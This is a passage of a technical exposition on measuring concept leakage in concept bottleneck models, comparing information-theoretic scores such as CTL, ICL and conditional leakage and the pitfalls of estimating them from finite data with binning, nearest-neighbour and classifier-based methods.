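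Researchers who study language models face the same choice between subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it. They train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal representation, to learn what the representation adds to a simpler baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares two methods. Baselined probing trains one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracts, as CTL does. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline and only one of them the representation, so it measures only what the representation adds to the information already in the baseline. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove that the two quantities are equal when the baseline is a function of the representation. For a learned concept, that condition means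 that $\hat{c}_i$ determines $c_i$, so the loss is zero.

### Conditional leakage

Conditioning on one annotation gives the information gained by one variable. Conditioning on all of them gives a measure for the whole model. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined leakage this way, as the information that soft concepts provide about the label beyond the hard ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the same formula and tested it in simulations:

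$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c},c)$$

This *conditional leakage* can't exceed $H(y \mid c)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the annotations are known. A complete concept set leaves no uncertainty, so conditional leakage is zero for any model, as in the OR example. It is also zero for every CBM trained on CUB's 112 species-level attributes, even one whose black-wings variable identifies all 200 species.

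It is also zero for the 3dshapes model that fell 67 percentage points short when it received the annotated concepts. Parisini and colleagues report that a head trained on those annotations reaches an accuracy of 1.000, so the learned concepts have nothing to add to them. Yet the model didn't use its concept variables as their names suggest.

Training can therefore encourage leakage even when the concept set is complete. One cause that Parisini and colleagues list is a head too simple to compute the label from the concepts. Joint training then favours an encoder that does part of that computation and passes on the result.

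Completeness is more than conditional leakage needs in order to vanish. Makonnen and colleagues point out that CBMs implicitly assume that the label is independent of the input given the concepts. Suppose a doctor grades an x-ray from the listed concepts but wavers at random between neighbouring grades. The concepts don't determine the grade, but nothing else in the image helps to predict it, so no encoder can produce conditional leakage. In general, since the learned concepts are computed from $x$,

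$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) \le I(y;x \mid c)$$

Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing by the right-hand side to get a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 would mean that the learned concepts carry everything the image adds to the annotations. The ratio is undefined when the image adds nothing, as is the case for every complete concept set.

CTL is different because it compares $\hat{c}_i$ with a single annotation, so information about the *other* annotated concepts counts as leakage. Writing $c_{-i}$ for those other concepts, the gain splits into two parts:

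$$I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i) = I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c) + \bigl[I(\hat{c}_i;c_{-i} \mid c_i) - I(\hat{c}_i;c_{-i} \mid c_i,y)\bigr]$$

The first part is the information the variable adds about the label beyond all the annotations. The bracket is the part that the other annotations account for. It equals the information $\hat{c}_i$ contains about the other concepts, minus the information it would still contain about them if the label were given. In the original OR example, the variable contains half a bit of information about the belly, all of which the label would also supply, so the bracket is 0.5 and accounts for the whole CTL. In the version that shows the belly only on black-winged birds, the half bit is irrelevant to the label, so the bracket and CTL are both zero.

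The next table compares the two measures. In the last three rows, wing colour and bill shape determine the species, but only wing colour is annotated.

| Case | Own concept | CTL | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR example, original $\hat{c}_1$ | 1 | 0.616 | 0 bits |
| Wing variable records wings and bill | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Wing variable records the bill only | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Partial swap of wings for bill | 0.80 | 0 | 0.2 bits |

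Conditional leakage shows whether the model has drawn on something outside the concept set, such as the signs of metastasis in the biopsy example, so it is the better guide for deciding whether to annotate more concepts. CTL shows whether a variable carries more information about the label than the concept it is named after. Someone who corrects a single concept needs CTL, because the correction also overwrites any other information the variable carried, whether or not another concept covers it.

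Ragkousis and Parbhoo use their definition to find where the concepts fall short. They train a decision tree on hard concepts and check whether soft values can split any of its final groups further. They estimate the leakage in a group as the reduction in label entropy from such a split. A model's overall conditional leakage could be small while one group of patients accounts for nearly all of it.

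Both measures ignore information that is irrelevant to the label. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a stricter condition, $I(\hat{c}_i;x \mid c_i) = 0$, under which a learned concept reveals nothing about the input beyond what its annotation does. They argue that the concept loss requires a variable to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other things, up to the entire input. In the bird example, encoding the lighting leaves CTL unchanged but raises $I(\hat{c}_i;x \mid c_i)$ from 0.5 bits to 1 bit. Any model that meets the condition has zero gain for each concept, and hence zero CTL. However, a probability that reflects the model's uncertainty usually fails the condition, because lower confidence on a blurred photograph reveals that the photograph is blurred.

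### Information that only a combination carries

CTL averages over single variables, and ICL averages over pairs. Suppose the label is 1 when a bird has either black wings or a striped belly, but not both, so $y = c_1$ XOR $c_2$. If the two properties are independent and each occurs in half the birds, knowing one of them leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each concept then has zero mutual information with the label, even though the two together determine it. The average label score would be zero, which would wrongly suggest that the concept set is useless for the task.

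The OR task has a milder form of the same effect. Each concept alone provides 0.31 bits about the label, which sums to 0.62, but the two together provide 0.81. The remaining 0.19 bits are available only from the combination.

These effects are usually called *synergy*, information that only a combination of variables carries, and *redundancy*, information that each variable carries on its own. The traditional measure of both adds up the information each variable carries separately and subtracts the information they carry together, which gives −1 bit for XOR and −0.19 bits for OR. A negative value points to synergy and a positive one to redundancy. But as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, this measure equals redundancy minus synergy, and the two can occur together, so a value of zero may mean that neither is present or that they cancel.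 According to *Partial information decomposition* (2024), entropy and mutual information alone cannot separate them, and researchers have struggled to find the right additional definition.

Synergy also complicates the word "gained". *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) splits the information one variable carries about a target into a unique part and a part shared with a second variable. The shared part cancels when CTL subtracts the annotation's information about the label from the learned concept's. The gain $I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i)$ contains the unique part plus any synergy with the annotation, which is information available only from the two together. If $y = c$ XOR $r$, where $c$ and $r$ are independent fair bits, and the learned variable for $c$ records $r$, that variable carries no information about the label by itself, but the gain is 1 bit because $c$ and $r$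 together determine the label.

A model could leak through synergy without raising any of the scores for single variables or pairs. Suppose the label is whether the bill is hooked, which has no annotation and is unrelated to wings or belly. The first variable records the wings and whether the photograph is bright. The second records the belly and whether "bright" and "hooked" match, meaning both are true or both are false. Neither variable alone gives any information about the bill, because half the birds have hooked bills in bright and dark photographs alike, but a head that receives both variables can always work out the bill.

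| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Own-concept score, both variables | 1 |
| CTL | 0 |
| ICL | 0 |
| Conditional leakage | 1 bit |

This encoding is contrived, and ordinary training does not favour it over a simpler leak. A training loss that penalises CTL and ICL, as in the work of Moreau and colleagues, would favour it, because such a loss penalises only leaks that are visible in single variables or pairs. Experiments would have to show whether models learn such encodings in practice. Measuring conditional leakage for the whole vector would detect them, but it requires working with all the concepts at once.

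An average CTL also doesn't show whether the variables are redundant. If all 112 variables of a CUB model carry the same extra bit about the species, that bit counts in full towards each variable's CTL. If each variable carries a different bit, the average is the same, although the head receives far more information about the species.

### Relabelling and use by the head

Mutual information does not change when a one-to-one function is applied to a variable, which is sometimes an advantage. A probability is a one-to-one function of its logit, so converting a logit CBM's outputs into probabilities does not change its exact own-concept score or CTL. If a logit CBM has a higher CTL than a soft CBM, the difference comes from what the two encoders learned, not from the scale of their outputs.

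Normalised mutual information also gives a concept and its negation the same score. For example, a variable that is 0 for black wings and 1 for all others has an own-concept score of 1 and a CTL of zero. A head trained on that variable can predict the label perfectly, but a user would mistake black wings for non-black ones and vice versa, and every correction would push the prediction the wrong way. Concept accuracy would reveal the reversal because it would be 0%. In a CBM, the concept loss normally prevents such reversals, so the risk is greater when someone matches variables to concepts after training.

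*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls what is missing a *sound translation*. The paper defines a model as interpretable to a user if running the model and translating its output into human terms always gives the same answer as translating its inputs and letting the user reason from them. A translation is sound if the objects that fit the original description also fit the translated one. For example, replacing "red" with the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but replacing it with "unum" (one) is not. The paper's conditions for checking interpretability efficiently include that the concepts preserve the input's information about the label, and that no other feature adds information once the concepts are known. Soundness is a separate requirement from these two. A high own-concept score shows that some translation from the variable to the concept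 exists, but not that the variable's name supplies that translation.

The scores also do not depend on the head. In the original OR example, the head that used only $\hat{c}_1$ failed under intervention. Another head, which predicts 1 whenever either variable is above 0.5, also classifies every bird correctly, and it stays correct after the same intervention because it still detects the striped belly. Both models have the same encoder, so they get the same scores. A CTL of 0.616 shows that the leaked information is available to the head, but only a test of the head itself can show whether the head uses that information.

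Low scores have the same weakness. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based CBM called ECBM had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a standard CBM, with each model trained once. ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the prediction doesn't require extra information in the concept variables. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a direct route from input to label as part of the concept representation, shared by all the concepts. Scores computed on this larger representation would include the information that bypasses the bottleneck.

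### Information that a head can extract

The most general objection to treating high mutual information as meaningful comes from the study of probes. By the *data-processing inequality*, no function of $x$ can contain more information about $y$ than $x$ does. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a sequence of vectors. Since different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, the vectors determine the sentence. They therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and show nothing about BERT.

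A similar problem arises with learned concepts. A computer stores a probability to many decimal places, so two photographs rarely get exactly the same value. If no two ever do, each value identifies one photograph, and the black-wings variable contains all the information in the photograph about the species. So does every other soft variable, however the model was trained. The exact CTL would then be at its maximum for every soft model and could not be used to rank them. Estimates from real data are lower because they can't resolve such fine differences. A binary variable avoids this problem because it can hold at most 1 bit.

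The obvious reply is that information matters only if something can extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, the coded messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, but this is no help to a reader who can't break the code. Their definition therefore names the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any of these rules achieves:

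$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid \hat{c}_i) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[\hat{c}_i](y)\bigr]$$

where $f[\hat{c}_i](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true label after seeing $\hat{c}_i$. The *usable information* is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with a reader who doesn't see $\hat{c}_i$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\hat{c}_i \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid \hat{c}_i)$$

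If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that a reader can always ignore the variable, which ensures that usable information is never negative. But the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because decoding a message makes more of it usable. Usable information is also asymmetric, because predicting the label from a variable may be easy while predicting the variable from the label is hard. A usable version of ICL would therefore have two values for each pair of variables.

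The bird example shows the difference if rules may only divide the values of $\hat{c}_1$ at one threshold and give one probability on each side. In the original version, a threshold of 0.25 separates the labels perfectly, so all 0.81 bits are usable. Suppose two of the values are swapped, so that birds with neither property get 0.4 and those with only a striped belly get 0.1. This only relabels the values, so CTL remains 0.616. But the label is now 1 at 0.1, 0 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.9, and no single threshold can isolate the middle value. The best rule divides at 0.5 and yields 0.31 bits, the same as the annotation.

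| Values for plain belly, striped belly and black wings | CTL | CTL with usable information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.616 | 0 |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable information. However, how much information is usable depends on the prediction head. A rule with two thresholds recovers the full 0.81 bits from the swapped version, so a variable that is safe with one head may leak with a more flexible one.

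Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers want to measure *ease of extraction*, and they recommend that future work define it. Their own results suggest that it affects the estimates. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT can't carry less information than fastText, because BERT's vectors determine the word. Their estimate for parts of speech in Turkish nevertheless favoured fastText by 4.2% of the entropy, which they attribute to the difficulty of recovering the word from BERT's vectors with finite training data.

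Two of the same researchers, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), later made the amount of data part of the definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They measure how much a variable helps a reader who starts with certain beliefs and learns from $N$ examples. The value can be negative. In their example, a reader expects two unrelated binary variables to match more often than chance, and seeing one makes the reader's prediction of the other worse by 0.085 bits. As $N$ grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the reader's set of possible beliefs includes the truth. If it doesn't, the measure approaches usable information under suitable conditions. The measure therefore distinguishes a leak that takes a million examples to decode from one that takes a hundred, even if their exact mutual information is equal.

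These replies change what a high score means for a CBM, but they don't make it harmless. No one trained BERT to discard information about grammar, so finding all of it there is unsurprising. A black-wings variable, by contrast, is supposed to discard nearly everything about the bird, so if the species can be recovered from it by any means, it has kept information it should have discarded. The leak matters for a particular model only if its head can decode it, so the head's family of functions is the natural choice for $\mathcal{V}$. Even then, the result describes the best rule in that family, and training may have found a different one.

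## Estimating the scores from finite data

In the bird examples, we knew the probability of every kind of bird. A researcher with a trained model has only a few thousand test images and must estimate mutual information from them. Researchers do this by counting how often values occur together, by measuring distances between neighbouring images, or by training classifiers. Each method has errors, and some are as large as the leakage under study.

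### Counting in bins

The simplest estimator divides the range of a learned concept into intervals, or *bins*, and counts the images of each species in each bin. Dividing the counts by the number of images gives the estimated probabilities used in the formula for MI. A yes-or-no annotation needs no bins because it has only two values.

*Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, describes two sources of error in this procedure. Binning discards differences between values in the same bin, and the observed frequencies only approximate the true probabilities. Narrower bins reduce the first error but increase the second, because each bin then contains fewer images.

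The hypothetical black-wings variable described earlier had a separate value for each of 200 species and so carried 7.6 bits. Ten bins can separate at most ten groups of species, which limits a binned estimate to $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits.

Equal-width bins work poorly for accurate models, because most of the probabilities these models output are near 0 or 1. If every value is below 0.1 or above 0.9, only two of ten equal-width bins are used, and 0.001 and 0.05 fall in the same bin. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid this because they are narrower where values are concentrated. They also give the same result for probabilities and logits, because converting one to the other preserves the order of the images.

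### Why chance looks like leakage

Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the roughly 5,800 images in CUB's test set. Each species has about 29 images, and in about 50 of the 200 species one side comes up at least 18 times. A binned estimate counts these chance imbalances as information about the species, and they don't cancel across species. Jerdee and colleagues explain that because MI can't be negative, random fluctuations in a finite dataset make its average positive even for unrelated variables.

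For two unrelated variables with $R$ and $C$ possible values and $N$ images, the average excess is approximately

$$\frac{(R-1)(C-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

The formula comes from a standard test of independence, in which $2N$ times the estimated MI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(R-1)(C-1)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

On CUB, $R$ is 200 and the label's entropy is about $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. An unrelated variable in ten bins gets an excess of $9 \times 199/11{,}600 = 0.154$ nats, or 0.029 of $H(y)$. An unrelated yes-or-no variable gets 0.017 nats, or 0.003 of $H(y)$. The difference is 0.026, which would look like leakage although neither variable carries information about the species.

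In CUB, though, the species determines each annotated attribute after the majority vote, so chance can't add to their mutual information. The more general approximation replaces $(R-1)(C-1)$ with $K - R - C + 1$, where $K$ is the number of combinations of values that can occur.

| Variable | Possible combinations with species | Excess in nats | Excess as a share of $H(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins, unrelated to species | 2,000 | 0.154 | 0.029 |
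| Yes or no, unrelated to species | 400 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Ten bins, follows its concept and nothing else | 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| CUB attribute, determined by species | 200 | about 0 | about 0 |

The ten-bin variable that follows its concept is the realistic model without leakage. It falls at random into one of the five upper bins when the concept is present and one of the five lower bins when it is absent. It predicts the concept perfectly and its true CTL is zero, but its estimated CTL would average 0.013. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.0523 for a standard CBM, so an error of 0.013 could matter in practice.

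Smaller datasets can have the same problem with far fewer classes. With 300 x-rays and four equally common grades, the estimated mutual information between the label and an unrelated variable in ten bins is too high by 0.045 nats, or 0.032 of the label's entropy.

These approximations assume that each cell contains many images. With 2,000 combinations for 5,800 images, each cell has about three images on average, and the true excess is about a tenth higher than they give. Finer bins increase the excess further. Once every image has its own bin, the estimated MI equals the label's entire entropy, whatever the variable measures.

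### Correcting for chance

*Adjusted mutual information*, which Vinh and colleagues introduced for comparing groupings, subtracts the average MI that chance would produce, so an unrelated variable scores zero on average. According to Jerdee and colleagues, the subtracted average is usually taken over all random groupings with the same group sizes as the real one.

A shuffled-label baseline uses simulation to estimate how much chance inflates the score, and it works with any estimator. The researcher shuffles the species labels among the images, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The average of the shuffled scores is the estimate, and comparing the real score with their spread shows whether it is higher than chance would plausibly produce.

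However, shuffling all the labels is the wrong baseline for CTL. It removes any leakage, but also the learned variable's relationship to its concept, so every species can appear in every bin. On CUB the baseline would be 0.029, although the chance excess of an accurate, leak-free variable is only 0.013. The same correction would subtract 0.003 from the annotation's score, which has almost no chance excess. The corrected difference for a leak-free variable would therefore average −0.013, so a real leak of that size would go unnoticed.

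A better baseline shuffles the learned values only among images with the same annotation. For example, it shuffles values among the black-winged birds and, separately, among all the other birds. This keeps the variable exactly as accurate about wings as the original but removes any other information about the species. The shuffled variable's score therefore shows what a leak-free variable of the same accuracy would get from the same images.

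This baseline also detects the partial swap described earlier, in which a wing variable lost 0.2 bits about the wings and gained 0.2 bits about the bill, so its CTL was zero. Shuffling within each annotation keeps the errors about the wings but removes the information about the bill. With enough data, the shuffled variable has 0.8 bits of information about the species, and the original has 1 bit.

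Jerdee and colleagues take a different approach, deriving the reduced mutual information described earlier by treating MI as a saving in message length. To transmit the species of every image, a sender gives the number of species, then the number of images of each, and finally the species of each image. If the receiver already knows which bin each image is in, the sender can replace the species totals with a table of how many images of each species fall in each bin, and the last step then takes fewer bits.

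Ordinary MI counts the information saved in the last step but not the information needed to describe the table. When every image has its own bin, each column of the table has one image, in the row for its species. The table therefore already gives every label, and the last step needs no more information. Reduced MI also counts the information needed to describe the table, which is why it is zero in this case.

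Treating unrounded probabilities as discrete values produces that extreme case. Even with ten bins, the table has 2,000 cells, and describing it takes a lot of information for a dataset of 5,800 images. The correction therefore matters much more here than in the bird example, where the table had six cells.

None of these corrections deals with the bias that comes from setting negative differences to zero. If a leak-free variable's estimated difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, replacing negative values with zero raises its average to 0.004. Averaging over 112 concepts doesn't remove this bias, because no concept can contribute a negative value to offset the positive ones. Reporting the average before this replacement would reveal the problem.

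### Nearest neighbours

Parisini and colleagues estimate CTL and ICL with a method from Kraskov and colleagues that needs no bins. For two learned concepts, such as the variables for black wings and striped belly, it works as follows:

1. Treat each image as a point whose coordinates are its two learned values. Define the distance between two images as the larger of the two coordinate differences.
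2. For each image, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is a small number such as 3.
3. Count how many other images are closer than this distance on the wing variable alone ($n_x$) and on the belly variable alone ($n_y$).
4. Average over all $N$ images:

$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \bigl\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \bigr\rangle$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets denote the average. The result is in nats.

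Suppose there are 1,000 images and $k$ is 3. If the two variables are unrelated and evenly spread, about 50 images lie within the required distance on each variable alone, and the formula gives about zero. If the two variables are related, images that are close on one tend to be close on the other, so the third neighbour is nearer, the two counts are smaller and the estimate is higher.

Using one distance to estimate the two separate entropies and the joint entropy makes most of the error cancel. If each were estimated separately with the same $k$, the errors would be at different scales and wouldn't cancel, because the third neighbour is farther away in the plane than on a single axis. The method also adapts to the data, because neighbours are closer together where there are more images.

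In numerical tests by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimate was zero on average for independent variables, whatever their distributions. They conjecture that this always holds but have no proof. This lack of average bias is a clear advantage over bins, although individual estimates still vary around zero and can be negative. The conjecture doesn't cover an accurate learned concept and the species, because those are related. CTL also subtracts a score for a discrete annotation, and the estimation error in that score is unlikely to match the error in the score for the continuous variable, so a shuffled baseline is still useful.

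The method is least reliable when dependence is strong, because it assumes that images are spread evenly across the small square around each point. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates how this assumption fails with strongly correlated data, where the neighbours lie along a narrow diagonal and leave most of the square empty.

The estimate also can't exceed $\psi(N)-\psi(k)$, which is 7.7 nats for 5,800 images and $k=3$. This is because the $k-1$ images closer than the $k$-th neighbour are close on both variables, so neither $n_x+1$ nor $n_y+1$ can be less than $k$. Two identical continuous variables would get this maximum value, although their mutual information is infinite.

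CTL needs the mutual information between a number and a discrete label. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) reviews an extension of the method, by Gao, Kannan and others, that handles such mixtures. The example here treats different species as far apart. For one photograph of a crow, the third-nearest crow on the black-wings variable is 0.01 away. If those three crows are 10% of all the crows, and 50 of the 5,800 birds (0.9%) are within the same distance, then crows are about twelve times as concentrated there as birds in general. The image therefore contributes roughly $\ln 12$, or 2.5 nats. The estimate is the average of these contributions over all images.

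The small-sample terms in the formula noticeably affect the score. With $k=3$ and 29 images per species, the version that Mesner and Shalizi attribute to Gao and Kannan's group gives a label score of about 0.91, instead of the correct 1, for a variable that separates all 200 species perfectly.

Numbering the species can also cause errors. If the software treats the species as the numbers 1 to 200, species 17 and 18 are a distance of 1 apart. This does no harm with probabilities, which never differ by more than 1. But logits can differ by much more, so a crow's nearest neighbour might be a bird of another species with an adjacent number. Estimates for a soft CBM and a logit CBM would then differ for reasons unrelated to leakage.

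Tied values also make estimation difficult. A hard CBM produces only zeros and ones, and a very confident soft CBM may produce many values that the computer rounds to exactly 1, so an image can have several neighbours at distance zero. In that case, the method of Gao and Kannan's group replaces $k$ with the number of tied images. Mesner and Shalizi point out that ties can also occur at distances above zero, where a fixed $k$ undercounts the neighbours and makes the estimate too low. They therefore count every image no farther away than the $k$-th neighbour.

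Their method also estimates conditional MI, so it might be used to measure conditional leakage, $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$. But they prove that their estimate tends to zero as the number of conditioning variables grows, and they note that the earlier methods behave the same way. With a hundred annotated concepts to condition on, an estimate near zero would be weak evidence that a model doesn't leak.

### The difference between two log-losses

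Classifiers can cope with more variables. Makonnen and colleagues estimate conditional leakage by training one classifier, $g_b$, to predict the label from the annotations, and another, $g_a$, to predict it from the annotations and the learned concepts together. They then compare how much probability each one gives to the correct label:

$$\hat{I}(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log g_a\bigl(y^{(n)} \mid \hat{c}^{(n)},c^{(n)}\bigr) - \log g_b\bigl(y^{(n)} \mid c^{(n)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

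where $n$ indexes the images. If the annotations alone give the correct grade of an x-ray a probability of 0.5, and adding the learned concepts raises this to 0.8, that x-ray contributes $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits.

Each classifier's average log-loss estimates a conditional entropy, and its expected value can't be lower than that entropy. The difference between two log-losses has no such guarantee, because the estimate is too low if $g_a$ performs worse than it should and too high if $g_b$ does.

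For example, suppose the label is $c_1$ XOR $c_2$ and both classifiers are linear. The annotations determine the label, but a linear classifier can't compute XOR, so $g_b$ has a log-loss of 1 bit. If one of the learned concepts contains the label, $g_a$ can reach a log-loss near zero. The estimated leakage is then nearly 1 bit, although the true conditional leakage is zero. The estimate still correctly describes the usable information that a linear head would gain from the learned concepts.

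Overconfidence has similar effects. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no label and reports 90% confidence has a log-loss of 0.47 bits. If it reports 99% instead, its log-loss rises to 0.68 bits with no change in accuracy. An error of 0.21 bits in $g_a$ would hide a leak of that size, and the same error in $g_b$ would make a leak appear where there is none.

Makonnen and colleagues therefore calibrate both classifiers by *temperature scaling*, which divides a classifier's logits by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. A single number can correct general overconfidence, but it can't correct a mix of overconfidence on some images and underconfidence on others.

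They measure log-loss on images held out from training, so chance patterns in the training set usually lower the estimate rather than raise it. They found a few negative estimates in their simulations and attribute them to noise and the limitations of the implementation. True leakage can't be negative, so a negative estimate is easy to recognise as an error, but one that is too low and still positive is not.

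### Continuous values and the denominator of ICL

CTL divides by the entropy of a discrete label, so its denominator is easy to estimate. ICL divides by $\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_i)H(\hat{c}_j)}$, and the entropy of a continuous learned concept is a different kind of quantity. Its usual definition, *differential entropy*, replaces probabilities with a density $p$:

$$h(\hat{c}_i) = -\int p(u)\log_2 p(u)\,du$$

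Differential entropy can be negative. It is 0 bits for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −1 bit for values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Zero is the maximum for values between 0 and 1, so the differential entropy of a soft concept is never positive. It is −3.3 bits if half of the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 and the other half between 0.95 and 1.

The formula for ICL can hide this problem because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Two soft concepts with differential entropies of −3.3 bits each would have a denominator of 3.3, which looks normal. But the denominator grows as the model becomes more confident, which lowers the score. If two concepts had values spread almost evenly, with differential entropies of −0.01 bits each, and shared 0.5 bits, the ratio would be 50.

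Logits have a similar problem, because multiplying a logit by 10 adds 3.3 bits to its differential entropy without changing its mutual information with any other variable. If one logit has positive differential entropy and another has negative, the square root of their product isn't a real number.

Rounding the values gives an ordinary entropy, but the result depends on the number of decimal places, as we saw with the arithmetic mean. Estimating mutual information and entropy by different methods can push the score above its maximum of 1. For example, if we use nearest neighbours for mutual information and ten bins for entropy, two identical continuous variables measured on 5,800 images would have an estimated mutual information of 7.7 nats and entropies of at most 2.3 nats, so their normalised score would be at least 3.4.

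ICL is thus guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 for discrete variables, but not for soft or logit CBMs. Using the same bins for the mutual information and the entropies restores the guarantee. It also keeps the chance excess small, because the table for two learned concepts has 100 cells instead of 2,000. For two unrelated variables in ten equally full bins, the excess is 0.007 nats, or 0.003 after normalisation. However, the score excludes any information that the variables share within a bin.

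Parisini and colleagues publish code with their paper, so anyone comparing a new model with their results can use the same calculation. ICL values calculated differently may not be comparable, even on the same images.

### The information-plane dispute

Similar problems led to a disagreement about how neural networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer's mutual information with the input against its mutual information with the label, in what is called the *information plane*. They estimated both quantities by binning each neuron's outputs. During training, the layers first gained information about the label and then slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and argued that it helps networks generalise to new data.

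Saxe and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found that compression depended mainly on the function each neuron applied to its input. Compression appeared with tanh, whose outputs flatten out near −1 and 1, but generally not with the widely used ReLU, which has no upper limit. Networks without compression could still generalise well.

In an ordinary network, the input determines each neuron's output, and therefore its bin. Knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about the bin, so the binned MI with the input equals the entropy of the bins. As training increases a tanh network's weights, more outputs move into the outermost bins and this entropy falls, although the exact outputs may still distinguish all the same inputs.

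Goldfeld and colleagues analysed the true MI between input and layer in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In a deterministic network, this MI is typically infinite when inputs and outputs are continuous, and it usually stays constant throughout training when the set of inputs is finite, so the changes in the plots could not have been changes in MI. They argued that the binned estimates had instead reflected how tightly the outputs clustered, and they added noise to the neurons to make the MI finite and able to vary. Mesner and Shalizi state a related condition for their estimator, loosely that no continuous variable may be a deterministic function of the others.

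A soft CBM resembles the tanh networks because its probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If longer training makes the model more confident, its values move into the outermost bins, and an estimate with equal-width bins may show leakage falling even though the head can still use the differences between those values. The condition that Almudévar and colleagues propose, $I(\hat{c}_i;x \mid c_i)=0$, is even harder to test, because the left-hand side is usually infinite for a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs. The label scores are safer because a discrete label has finite entropy, which makes $I(\hat{c}_i;y)$ finite.

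### Vectors and the limits of sample size

Estimation gets much harder when each learned concept is a vector, as in a concept embedding model. The bias of the nearest-neighbour method shrinks at a rate of roughly $N^{-1/d}$, according to a result that Mesner and Shalizi cite, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions of the two variables. At that rate, halving the bias takes about four times as many images for two single numbers, and about $2^{32}$, or 4 billion, times as many for two vectors of 16 numbers each. Comparing models with vectors of different lengths is risky, since the estimates can differ even if the true MI is the same.

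A better estimator can't remove every limit of this kind. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), McAllester and Stratos proved that a method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can't give a high-confidence lower bound on MI greater than the order of $\ln N$ from $N$ samples. Doubling the amount of information that can be certified therefore requires roughly squaring the number of samples. The ceiling of 7.7 nats for nearest neighbours also grows logarithmically with the sample size.

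This limit matters less for CTL than for ICL. On CUB, $\ln N$ is about 8.7 nats and the label's entropy is 5.3 nats, so the theorem doesn't rule out measuring a large leak of label information. For ICL, two continuous learned concepts can share far more than 8.7 nats, and two vectors even more, so a very strong dependence may be impossible to distinguish from an infinite one.

### What a reported score should state

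Because of these effects, a CTL of 0.04 can mean quite different things in two papers. A reader needs at least the following to interpret it:

- The denominator, and for ICL also how the researcher calculated the entropy of a continuous variable.
- The estimator and its settings, such as the number and type of bins, the value of $k$, or the classifiers and their calibration.
- The number of images, the number of label classes, and whether the images come from the test set.
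- The score on shuffled data, with the shuffling done among images that share an annotation.
- An interval, with an explanation of what varied to produce it.

The usual bootstrap for a confidence interval draws images at random with replacement, so some appear more than once. In a nearest-neighbour estimate, a repeated image has its own copy at distance zero, which makes the dependence look stronger than it is. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids these copies, but the interval must then allow for the smaller sample size.

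Neither method captures how much the score varies when the same design is trained again from a different random starting point. The Leakage Criterion of Parisini and colleagues requires high statistical confidence that one model's score exceeds another's. An interval based on resampled images can provide that confidence for two particular trained models, but comparing two designs requires several training runs of each.

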